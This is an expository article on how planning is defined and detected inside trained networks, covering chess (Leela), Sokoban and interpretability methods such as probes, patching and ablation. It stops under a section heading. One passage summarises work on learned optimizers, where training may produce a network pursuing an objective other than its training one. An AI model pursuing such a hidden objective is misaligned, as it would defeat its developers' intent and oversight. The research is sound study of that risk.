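# How planning was defined before it was found in chess, Sokoban and rhyme-writing networks

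## What planning inside a network could mean, and how one looks for it

Planning, in the broad sense, means choosing a step based on the steps that could follow it. Programmers have written planning procedures into computer programs since the 1960s. In a neural network, training adjusts the numerical weights, often many millions of them, until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down how the network produces them. Between 2019 and 2026, several research groups reported that some networks also plan internally. They studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program; agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a walled grid onto marked squares; and language models that write rhyming couplets.

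Good play alone cannot establish that a network plans. For example, a network might respond to a chess position with a knight move that attacks the enemy king and queen at once, which players call a fork. It could have chosen the move by looking ahead to the king leaving check and the knight then taking the queen. But it could also have applied a rule about the present position, that a knight does well on any safe square from which it attacks two valuable pieces. This rule involves no future moves, yet it produces the same output. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined whether Leela's network looks ahead or relies on such rules. They took the second possibility seriously because earlier work suggested that networks of this type tend to add together the results of many shallow computations.

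Psychologists have the same trouble with people. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes planning as inherently unobservable and illustrates the problem with a famous experiment, the two-step task. A participant makes a first choice, which leads by a common or a rare transition to a second choice, which may pay money. If a reward follows a rare transition, someone who learns by trial and error will repeat the first choice, while someone who plans with a model of the task will switch, because the other first choice usually leads to the place where the money was. Some researchers have since argued that a more sophisticated kind of trial-and-error learning could produce the planner's pattern, and others that planning on mistaken assumptions could produce the trial-and-error pattern. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure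 learning by mice in complex environments* lists habit, trial-and-error learning and working memory among the strategies that can be mistaken for planning.

One advantage of studying a network rather than a person or a mouse is that researchers can read and change every number in it. They still have to decide what would count as a plan, and the fields that study planning had given different answers.

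### Four definitions

In classical AI, a planning problem starts from a complete description of a small world. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) defines the problem with five parts: a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀ in S, a set of goal states, a set of actions A, and a transition function δ, which gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state. In its example, a person is in a locked house without the keys and wants to be outside with them. Getting the keys, unlocking the door and leaving is a plan, because each action is possible in the state the previous one produced and the last state is a goal. A simple forward search extends sequences by one possible action at a time and returns the first one that reaches a goal. It may try many sequences, but it never has to rank successful ones, because a goal is either met or not.

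Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has a related notion called decision-time planning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as choosing the best action at each step by planning forward from the current state with a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. The agent may know this model from the start or have learned it. In one common version, the agent plans to a fixed depth, takes only the first action, observes the result and plans again. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) specifies that the agent judges predicted outcomes by its current estimates of value and takes the most promising action. It distinguishes this from background planning, in which an agent uses a model to improve itself while it is not acting. The reports about trained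 networks concern decision-time planning.

Many agents are built without a world model, and researchers call them model-free. On the usual definition, they cannot plan, however well they play. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) objected that such definitions describe a mechanism, explicit look-ahead, but leave out its effect, foresight.

Neuroscientists had to define planning without starting from a model that somebody had built. Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, defined it as selecting actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes". This leaves open how the brain predicts those outcomes and how many courses of action it considers. A later definition by Kuperwajs and colleagues, including Mattar, is stricter on the second point. It says that a planner simulates the consequences of potential courses of action and selects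 the one with the highest expected value. Taken literally, this requires a lot of computation even for short plans. With K options at each of N steps there are Kᴺ sequences, so 30 legal moves at each of three turns already give 27,000. People evidently search only part of this tree of possibilities, and experiments have shown them dropping unpromising branches early. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* does without tree search. It proposes a circuit that settles on a whole sequence of actions from goals and constraints, weighing many futures in parallel, whereas ordinary search considers them one at a time.

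The remaining definition comes from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) were concerned that training might produce a network with an objective different from the one it was trained on. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Planning algorithms qualify because they search through possible plans. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no procedure. On this view, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so observing its behaviour is not enough to tell.

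The definitions come apart on three points.

| Definition | Explicit world model | Comparison of alternatives | Evaluation of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical AI | Required; comes with the problem | Not required: any sequence that reaches a goal will do | Goal met or not met |
| Reinforcement learning | Required; known or learned | Required: the agent takes the most promising action | By estimated value |
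| Neuroscience, after Mattar and Lengyel | Not mentioned | Perhaps implied by "selecting" | By desirability |
| Learned optimizer, after Hubinger and colleagues | Not mentioned | Required: search through a space of candidates | By an objective represented inside the system |

These differences affect which networks count as planning. Suppose the network in the chess example represents the capture of the queen two moves ahead, and outputs the fork because of it, but never represents any other continuation. It has a kind of foresight, but it is not an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it has not searched through possibilities. Under a strict reading of the reinforcement learning definition, it would not count as planning because it lacks a world model. A researcher in classical planning would ask whether the network had worked out that the king's move and the capture follow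 from the fork.

Look-ahead means representing a future step and using that representation to choose the present one. Search also compares several lines of future steps before choosing. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction and claim only look-ahead. Planning can be the broad word for both. Its opposite is improvisation, in which each step comes from the present context without the guidance of any representation of a later step. Some studies define planning more narrowly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) drops the explicit world model from its definition and requires only that a Sokoban agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences and act under their influence.

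### Reading and changing a network's internal numbers

When a network processes an input, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. If the network represents a future move, that representation must be somewhere in its activations.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k. It multiplies these weights by the activations g, adds up the products to get a score wₖ · g, and outputs the answer with the highest score. If a probe can predict from the activations which move the network will play two turns later, the activations contain that information in some form. However, the probe might be computing the answer itself. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board and compared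 the two, and Jenner and colleagues ran their probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Such controls do not solve a harder problem, which is that the network may not use the information a probe decodes. An undefended queen is likely to be captured, so a probe that detects "this queen is undefended" will often predict the capture correctly, even if the network represents nothing about future captures. Or the network may forecast the capture for some other purpose, with no effect on the knight move. However accurate a probe is, it cannot distinguish these cases from look-ahead, so one has to intervene in the network to tell them apart.

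In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one position, then on a slightly altered one, perhaps with a pawn added that guards the queen's square. The researcher then reruns the original position, replacing the activations at one chosen place with those from the altered position. If the network's confidence in the fork drops sharply, that place held information that differs between the two positions and affects the output. The method shows where this information is but not what it means, and how much it can show depends on the alteration. Jenner and colleagues point out that if the two positions differ too much, many activations will also differ, and the researcher will learn nothing specific about look-ahead. An alteration that disrupts both simple rules and foresight cannot distinguish between them either.

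Ablation is a cruder method that removes an activation or a connection, by setting it to zero or by other means, to see how the output changes. In a network that plays chess by passing information between squares, researchers can cut a single path from the square of a later move to the square of the present one. A large effect shows that the output depended on that path in that position. But networks seldom encounter such artificial zeros in normal operation, and a network can fail merely because it has been damaged. Researchers therefore usually cut comparable connections elsewhere to see whether this does as much harm. A small effect does not prove that the path was irrelevant, since another path may carry the same information.

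Steering, by contrast, adds a direction v to the network's activations. The researcher replaces the activations g with g + αv, where α sets the strength of the push and v is often the weights of a probe that worked. If v stands for "push this box left" and the agent then pushes the box left, the direction can govern behaviour, which a probe alone could not show. But an intervention can work without reproducing what the network normally does. A strong enough push may produce values that no ordinary input would produce, or may act directly on the choice of the next move and bypass the process that usually leads up to it. The evidence is more persuasive when the network then adapts its intermediate steps coherently to the plan that the researcher put there.

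All of these methods are easiest to use when the researcher already has a candidate in mind. A probe for future moves cannot reveal that the network keeps track of something else. Language models have far too many candidates to list, so researchers often extract features instead. They train a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set, and then look at which texts make each direction respond. A direction that responds to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word or a legal term, is a feature. Researchers can find representations this way without having hypothesised them, but the dictionary rebuilds the activations only approximately, and a person has to name each concept after looking at examples. Like a successful probe, a feature is evidence only that something is present until somebody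 suppresses or amplifies it and the output changes accordingly.

### What a study can fix in advance

A researcher who says beforehand what planning would look like may be committing to four things: a definition of planning, a guess about where in the network the plan sits and in what form, a choice of inputs on which to test the network, and a choice of tool. The last three don't follow from the definition, though the guess about form often largely determines the tool.

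Bush and colleagues are unusually open about the assumptions behind their probes. They assumed that their agent would store information about each square of the board at the matching place in its activations, so they used probes that take one small patch of activations as input. They also assumed that the information would be represented linearly, so they used linear probes. They add that both assumptions might fail for other agents, which would then require probes that take a whole layer as input, or nonlinear probes.

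Whether a probe finds a plan can depend on the form researchers expect the plan to take. Bush and colleagues tested the idea that the agent stored its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. If it did, a probe should be able to read off its action one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on. They trained probes for each of the next ten steps and gave them the agent's entire state at a layer, but these did only slightly better than probes that saw only the board. Yet probes with 64 times fewer parameters did well at predicting, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both tests used the same definition of planning, so if the team had tried only the first, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan. They say that the first result falsifies the list hypothesis, which is a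 little strong, because these probes would not have detected a list stored in some nonlinear code.

The choice of inputs can skew a result the other way. A position with one obvious capture requires no foresight, so a random sample of chess positions might hide a real effect. Jenner and colleagues therefore kept only puzzles that a weaker version of the network got wrong and the full version got right. This is a sensible way to find look-ahead if it exists anywhere, but the result doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play, and they don't claim that it does.

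So a failure to find planning may mean that the network doesn't plan, that researchers looked for the plan in the wrong place or the wrong form, or that the test positions didn't require one. A success is less ambiguous, but it holds only for the inputs tested and the definition of planning used.

### Whether the concepts must come first

This bears on a disagreement about method among researchers in AI alignment, who try to make sure that AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Some hold that concepts such as agency, goals and planning need clarifying before anyone can find them in a network. If a concept is vague enough, they argue, almost any regularity in the activations will pass for an instance, and nobody can be shown wrong. Others would rather look first. They reply that training need not produce structures that match our definitions, and that a definition written before looking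 may lead people to search for something no network contains and miss what is there.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, is an example of work that begins with the concept. It defines the learned optimizer in detail, and its concrete examples are mostly systems whose designers had built in the planning or optimization. Hubinger and colleagues did not regard the concept as finished. They were ultimately worried about a system that steers towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for this. Someone who looked only for search inside networks might therefore miss some systems that pursue such objectives.

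The experimental studies don't fit neatly into either camp. Guez and colleagues declined to commit to any definition that depends on an agent's inner workings, but they stated in advance what behaviour they would expect from a planner. Jenner and colleagues had a definite guess, based on how the network computes its output, about where it would represent future moves, so they knew roughly where to look. But a team member first noticed the component that seemed to carry information from a later move back to the present one during exploratory experiments. The team then tested that conjecture by ablation and modelled their probe on the component's arithmetic.

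## Chess: looking for future moves on the squares where they land

Jenner and colleagues never define look-ahead formally. Their working definition comes from their main claim, that Leela internally represents the best future moves and that these representations are causally important for the move it outputs now. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner, who led the project, said that ideally the team would have found a clear search tree inside the network, with moves branching into replies and further moves, but they settled for something much broader. He called the definition rough and said it came mainly from what they could show the network doing, so the definition did not fully precede the evidence.

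It covers at least two different algorithms. A network might start from an attractive future move, such as a checkmate, and choose the present move that prepares it. Or it might consider several present moves, find a good follow-up to each, and judge the moves by their follow-ups. Jenner told Filan that the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

Jenner and colleagues first thought of training probes for future board positions. But a linear probe needs its target in a fixed format, and two equally sensible ways of encoding a chess position may not be linear transformations of each other. It was also unclear whether the network would represent only the most likely future position, several positions with their probabilities, or a separate position for each move it could make. A single future move on a known square was much easier to look for.

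### One position for each square

The full Leela program combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores many continuations before choosing a move. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied only the policy network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass, so any look-ahead they found would have to happen inside the network. The policy network plays well without search. A bot that uses only the policy network of a slightly smaller version of Leela has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which they place far above most amateurs and clearly below the best human players.

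Leela's developers trained this version to match the results of tree searches run by an earlier model. They didn't explicitly train it to look ahead, but looking ahead would be one way to predict moves that came from search. Before the project began, Jenner felt fairly sure that a network this strong had to be doing something like search, but he was less sure that anyone could find clear signs of it.

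Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A language model keeps a separate list of activations for each word or piece of a word in its input, while Leela keeps one for each of the 64 chess squares. The squares exchange information through components called attention heads, 24 in each layer. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information the first receives from the second, so each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

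Leela's score for a move depends only on the final activations on the square the piece leaves (the source square) and the square where it lands (the target square). The team guessed that earlier layers might also represent future moves on their source or target squares. If Leela represents a rook move to h4 that lies two turns ahead, the representation should be on h4 or on the square the rook would leave.

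This guess mattered more for interpreting the results than for obtaining them. The patching experiments covered all 64 squares, so they could have detected important information anywhere on the board. But without a reason to expect a future move to be stored on its own squares, the team could not have argued that an effect on h4 was related to the rook moving there. The guess does not seem to have been a confident prediction. Jenner and colleagues describe the importance of the later move's target square as a surprise, and they had expected the source square to be just as good a candidate.

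Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game, so the researchers would have had to invent a plausible history for every position they altered. To avoid this, they fine-tuned the network to work from the current position alone. The fine-tuned network played as well as the original, and the attention heads they had already interpreted seemed to behave as before, though they checked this only informally.

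### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 tactics puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from human games. In each puzzle, the player to move has only one winning move at each of their turns. Lichess also supplies the principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. The team required at least three moves, counting both sides: the player's first move, the opponent's reply, and the player's second move, which is called the "third move" here.

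Many of these puzzles can be solved with simple rules. To remove them, the team used a much weaker chess network, Little Demon 2 (390,000 parameters), and applied three filters.

| What had to be true of a puzzle | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The weak network misses every move the player has to make | At most 10% probability on each | Simple rules should not be enough |
| Leela finds every move the player has to make | At least 50% on each | The researchers know which future line to look for |
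| The opponent's reply is predictable | At least 50% from the weak network | There is one third move to look for, and it does not depend on the reply |

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the total.

The running example shows the kind of position the filters favour. White moves a knight to g6 and checks the black king in the corner. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The first move sacrifices a knight, so it makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

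Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and judging whether they seemed interesting, and they write that they did not tune the thresholds on their experimental results. They also report that their first experiments, on puzzles not yet filtered with the weak network, gave promising but very noisy results and often small effects. The results became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve. The results therefore had some influence on the decision to filter this way, even if they had none on the exact thresholds, and the effect sizes apply only to positions in which Leela outplays a weak network.

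The weak network also helped to produce the altered positions for activation patching. Using another puzzle from the dataset changed too much. Small changes made by hand worked better, provided that they affected the best move subtly. The team then automated this with a program that generated a few hundred candidates for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. The program kept those that cut Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's confidence in it. It also rejected changes that improved the player's position, such as by exposing the opponent's queen to capture, because these spoil the correct move only by making another move better. From the rest, it chose the change that least affected the weak network's output.

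In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, between h4 and the king, where an extra pawn would block the rook's check. The knight can still go to g6 and the pawn can still take it, but checkmate no longer follows. A rule based only on the knight and its surroundings would probably not detect this difference, but a network that computes the rook move should.

### The importance of h4

The team measured the effect of each intervention by the drop in the log-odds of the correct move. If the network gives a move probability p, the move's log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Log-odds capture a fall from 99% to 95% as a substantial loss of confidence, while plain probabilities show only a small change because the move remains the clear favourite.

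They then patched one square at a time, in one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, the squares that matter change from layer to layer. In the early layers, the altered square h6 matters most because nothing else in the input has changed. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, although no piece stands on it and the knight move does not go there. In the late layers, g6 matters most because the output takes the knight move's score from that square.

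The same pattern appears across the whole dataset. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%.

Jenner and colleagues chose a demanding comparison. For each puzzle, they excluded the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, then took the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares. These maxima averaged 0.55 in layer 10, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. The square they had picked for its role in the principal variation had a far larger effect, on average, than the best of 61 others picked after the fact. This would be hard to explain if the square were important only for some general reason, such as being near the king.

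The effect varied a good deal around the average. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. The team looked at some of these by hand and usually found a reasonable explanation, but Jenner conceded that readers might not be convinced by it. Where the intervention worked, it often cut the probability of the best move from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

The main experiments measured the probability that Leela's policy output gave to the correct move. Leela also has a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. When the researchers measured the estimated chance of winning instead, the interventions had broadly the same effects. This makes it less likely that the interventions had only damaged the part of the network that outputs the first move. However, the value output shares almost all of its computation with the policy output, so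 this is not an independent replication.

### A path from the third move to the first

If information about the rook move is stored on h4, it has to reach g6 to influence the knight move. To find out how, the team patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer, had a much larger average effect than any other head.

Some head will always come first in a sweep of this kind, so a head's top rank alone is weak evidence. L12H12 was interesting because of a pattern that one of the authors noticed in its weights. The weight for moving information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square was often large. It was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of the puzzles, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares.

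The team then tested the suspicion by ablation, setting only this one weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, which is enough to take its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had much less effect. Removing a single weight can therefore overturn a decision, even though the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position.

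Jenner and colleagues describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from the later move to the earlier one. This fits the order of the layers, since the third move's target square is most important around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target square is most important after layer 12.

This is the best evidence in the study that the network uses what it stores about the third move, because the test cut a specific route between two squares already identified from the principal variation. The evidence covers only a minority of positions, since cutting the route did not produce a drop of that size in nearly 90% of the puzzles. In those puzzles, other heads may do the same job, as the authors suggest, or the network may have found the move in some other way.

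### What the rook would do on h4

A player considering a rook move to h4 also has to consider what the rook would attack from there. The team looked for this step in heads whose weights resemble the way pieces move. In a knight head, each square receives information mainly from squares a knight's move away. By inspecting weights in random positions, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. They left out kings because king moves were too rare in the puzzles, pawns because they capture differently from the way they advance, and queens because the network seems to handle them mostly by combining rook and bishop heads.

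For each puzzle, they took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and cut all information flowing out of that move's target square, with one exception. They kept the connection to the square the piece would come from, so that the network could still represent the move itself and would lose only its consequences. In the knight puzzle, this would mean cutting the flow out of h4 in every rook head, except to d4. The network should then fail to register that a rook on h4 gives mate. (The experiment in fact left this puzzle out, because the team used only principal variations longer than three moves, where there is still something to work out after the third.)

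In 60% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the flow out of the same square in heads for the wrong kind of piece had little effect, as did cutting the flow out of a random square in the right heads. Only cutting the combination of piece and square that occurs in the principal variation substantially lowered the log-odds.

The effect is much more common than that of L12H12, but the intervention is also much larger, removing dozens of weights in each of more than twenty heads, and its meaning is less certain. The paper acknowledges that these heads probably also do many simpler jobs, such as registering which squares the pieces attack now. The network evidently needs information about what a rook could do from h4, but the result alone does not show that it gets this information by first representing the rook as already there.

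### Reading the third move with a probe

To find out whether the activations on the third move's target square identify the move, the team trained a probe whose form they copied from L12H12. An attention head computes its weight for a pair of squares largely from a product of their activations, and the probe does the same. Let h_y be the activations on square y, and t₁ the target square of the first move. Apart from a learned constant, the probe gives each square y the score

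h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁

where training finds the two matrices U and V. The softmax function then turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and the square with the highest one is the probe's prediction for the third move's target. A second probe of the same form starts from that square and predicts where the piece will come from. The researchers trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the other 30%.

Accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of the network with random weights, reached 15%. That is above the 1.6% expected from random guessing among 64 squares, presumably because even an untrained network passes along some information about the board. But it is far below 92%, so most of the probe's accuracy on the trained network must come from what that network learned.

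The high figure also depends on the puzzles. The filters had removed every position in which the opponent's reply was hard to predict or Leela had no clear next move, so there was almost always one right answer. Comparing the probe with the random copy does not rule out that the probe predicts the move from facts about the present position, such as which pieces are undefended. Jenner told Filan that he would have found the probe result alone suggestive, but would have hesitated to say anything about the network's mechanism.

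He relied for that on the interventions, which do not use the probe. The team did not show that steering with the probe's directions could make Leela choose a particular other move. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but other changes of similar size harmed its play about as much. The interventions, however, require an argument that what they disturb is a future move.

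### Look-ahead or a well-learned pattern

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues thought this argument failed because the network could have learned a long, detailed pattern in which knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the file in front of the king. With more training, it would also learn that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network needs information about h4 to determine whether the pattern applies, so interfering with h4 would hurt its performance just as it did in the experiments.

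The commenter thinks the difference is how far the ability generalises. If no bishop had ever blocked such a mate in the training games, a network that had only learned patterns would still choose the knight move, while one that looked ahead would follow the rook to h4, find the bishop's reply and reject the line.

Jenner replied that he saw no sharp boundary between a narrow rule and a general algorithm. A rule might apply only to these exact squares, or it might extend by small steps to the mirror image on the other side of the board, to any pawn that cannot capture without exposing its king, to every mate by a rook, and so on. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. He considered the attention heads evidence of a mechanism that works across many different positions, and the probe more debatable evidence of the same.

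The commenter proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced mate, but leaving one tactical pattern out of the mate examples. If the network looked ahead, it should still predict those mates correctly, because it would have learned the moves and could evaluate where they led. Jenner expected the network to succeed on a narrow pattern even without looking ahead if the two predictions shared most of the network, so he and the commenter disagreed about what a success would prove.

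The two were applying different standards. Under the working definition, a learned pattern counts as look-ahead if one part of it stands for "the rook can mate on h4" and the choice of g6 depends on that part. It doesn't matter how the network came to represent the future move or whether it would cope with an unfamiliar combination. The commenter wanted something closer to calculation, in which the network goes through the moves and assesses the position they lead to. By that standard the study is inconclusive, although the simplest version of the pattern theory doesn't easily explain why the same rook heads matter in so many puzzles.

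### What the choice of puzzles left out

Jenner and colleagues excluded every puzzle that Leela failed. They first explained that they had no reason to expect the network to represent the best line in a puzzle it got wrong. In the final version of the paper, they say instead that Leela may well represent a wrong continuation in such puzzles, but that there are many wrong continuations and they would not know which to look for. If so, Leela might still look ahead in the puzzles it fails, but along a wrong line, which the experiments could not detect. Because the experiments include no failures, they also cannot show whether look-ahead makes the difference between success and failure. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) later applied the same tests to puzzles from the excluded group.

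The study also left out easy positions. Jenner observed informally that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions. When Filan asked whether the network stops looking ahead in such positions, Jenner guessed that it always looks ahead to some extent, because it is probably hard for a network to switch a mechanism off completely, and that simpler rules often determine the move first. The study did not test this guess. Jenner also pointed out that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much of its strength comes from look-ahead.

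Requiring a predictable reply made the experiments feasible because the researchers always knew which third move to look for. But it also removed most positions in which the network would have had to weigh several continuations, which ruled out evidence of search. The researchers did test a few hand-made positions in which two different first moves led to mate. Interfering with one move left the network's evaluation high, while interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects, as if the network had encoded that either move would win. They could not find many such positions automatically and did not publish the test. Cruz (2025) studied alternative moves and longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

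A more puzzling result is that the squares of Black's reply, the second move, were not comparable in importance to the target square of the third. Black has to take the knight before White can mate, and a player who calculates the line has to foresee this. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have mattered little because it is usually obvious, which the filters had largely ensured, or that the test may be unable to detect its role. If an intervention kept the network from accounting for Black's best reply, the network would rate the knight move no lower than before, and perhaps higher, so the log-odds of the correct move would not fall. Jenner also mentioned a head that seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the paper does not include it. It remains possible that Leela connects the first and third moves without representing the reply, which would be a strange way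 to calculate a variation but would still satisfy the working definition.

The filters also changed the kind of tactic under study. The first and second moves have the same target square in 83% of the final puzzles, compared with 47% of the original dataset, typically because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The weak network probably fails on sacrifices especially often, so keeping the puzzles it fails to solve raises their share.

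An appendix reports the results separately for the two groups. Most effects are in the same direction in both, but they are generally much stronger where the target squares are the same. L12H12 is an exception. In the roughly 3,800 of the 22,500 puzzles where the target squares differ, cutting the head's path from the third move's target to the first move's target did less damage than cutting all its other paths together, the reverse of the main result. The authors suggest that the head may have a different, and apparently less important, function in these positions.

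When the first two moves land on the same square, it is harder to show that information travels from the third move to the first. The knight lands on the square where the pawn then captures it, so the path could in principle relate to the opponent's move instead. To check, the team took puzzles where the first two squares differ and cut the path from the third move's target square to the second's. This had an even smaller effect than cutting the path to the first, so they conclude that the first move's square is probably the relevant one. But they could run this check only in puzzles where the path to the first move was already weak, which leaves some doubt about what L12H12 carries in the sacrifices that make up most of the data.

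## Chess re-examined: longer lines, alternative moves and look-ahead that is overruled

Jenner and colleagues saw stronger effects in puzzles where the opponent captures the first piece on the square where it just landed. Cruz built on this by sorting longer lines according to their landing squares. Each new landing square gets the next number, and the numbers for successive moves form the line's label. The knight sacrifice belongs to group 112, because the knight and the pawn that takes it both land on g6, and the rook then lands on h4. A line with three different landing squares belongs to group 123. Cruz ignored the squares the pieces start from, after checking in group 112 that they made no real difference.

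A line counts both sides' moves, so its fifth move is the player's third and its seventh is the player's fourth. Cruz reused Jenner and colleagues' puzzles for lines of three and five moves. Suitable seven-move puzzles are rare, so Cruz collected 2,200 from Lichess under looser conditions. The weak network could give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be predictable.

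In most groups, patching the landing square of the fifth move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move. The effect was strong in group 11223 and almost absent in group 11233. According to Cruz, the difference depends on how the last three moves relate to each other:

| Landing squares of three successive moves | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent takes the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
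| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player takes the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The order of the effects is the same for the third and fifth moves. At the seventh, the first two patterns have about equal effects and the last is still the weakest. This regularity is better evidence of a general mechanism than the size of any single effect, since there is no obvious reason for a collection of unrelated rules to produce the same order two turns later. But Cruz concedes that the experiments can't determine whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

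The attention heads also behave differently from group to group, and an average over all puzzles hides most of these differences. Patching the output of L12H12, the head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out, lowered the log-odds by 0.73 in group 112, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 33%. No single head had a strong effect in groups 122 and 123. In some five-move groups, L12H12 appears to carry information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's, but in group 12334 it carries information mainly from the third move's square, contrary to Cruz's hypothesis. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't.

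Cruz concludes that the network considers moves up to the seventh. The evidence is fairly good for the fifth move but weak for the seventh. In group 1123456, patching the seventh move's square had only a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The looser filter, which admitted easier puzzles and less predictable lines, may also have reduced the effect.

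In the first study, the squares of the opponent's replies had seemed unimportant. In the longer lines, patching the square of the second or fourth move again had little effect when it was distinct from the other moves' squares. But probes could read both moves from the activations with high accuracy, so Leela seems to encode the replies, though it is still unknown whether it uses them.

### Positions with two good first moves

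To find out whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. After either move, Leela also had to give at least 70% to one particular reply and then at least 70% to one particular third move. One of the two lines had to be the principal variation, which could not end in checkmate. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, so that a patch on one square would disturb only one of these moves. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all these conditions.

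With the two lines labelled A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the log-odds of A's first move. Patching the landing square of B's third move often did so too, and the reverse also held. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line and varied between groups, the largest of which had only 111 puzzles. Still, they are evidence that Leela represents a later move on each of two lines and that both representations influence its output, which the first study had not shown.

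Showing that Leela compares the lines is harder. Its move probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens B's first move will raise the probability of A's. Suppose the first moves of A and B have 45% each and all other moves share 10%. If a patch cuts B's weight to a third and leaves everything else alone, A rises to 64% although the network's score for A hasn't changed. The result is therefore what one would expect if Leela scored each move separately, based on that move's own continuation, and the scores affected each other only when the output turned them into probabilities.

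Cruz's ablations of L12H12 support the same conclusion. In these positions, the head seems to carry information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant exchange between lines. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used another method to reach a similar view of a different Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They extracted features from its attention and other layers, suppressed them one at a time, and measured how each suppression changed the probability of a given move and the strength of later features. They used the results to draw a separate diagram for each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, which is consistent with an output stage that scores each pair of source and target squares independently.

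This could count as search in a minimal sense. If the score for each first move reflects how good its continuation is, picking the highest score amounts to comparing continuations. But Cruz didn't show that the scores track the quality of the lines. The test damaged information about a later move, without checking whether Leela's preference shifted accordingly when one line was made to end better or worse. The lines also aren't completely separate. In a few hand-made positions with two different mates, L12H12 also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. The results support look-ahead along several lines, but they don't establish search in any stronger sense.

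Cruz also noticed that L12H12 tended to connect the third and first moves of the principal variation even in puzzles where Leela rated another first move higher. The head apparently worked as usual on the correct line even though the network got the puzzle wrong.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

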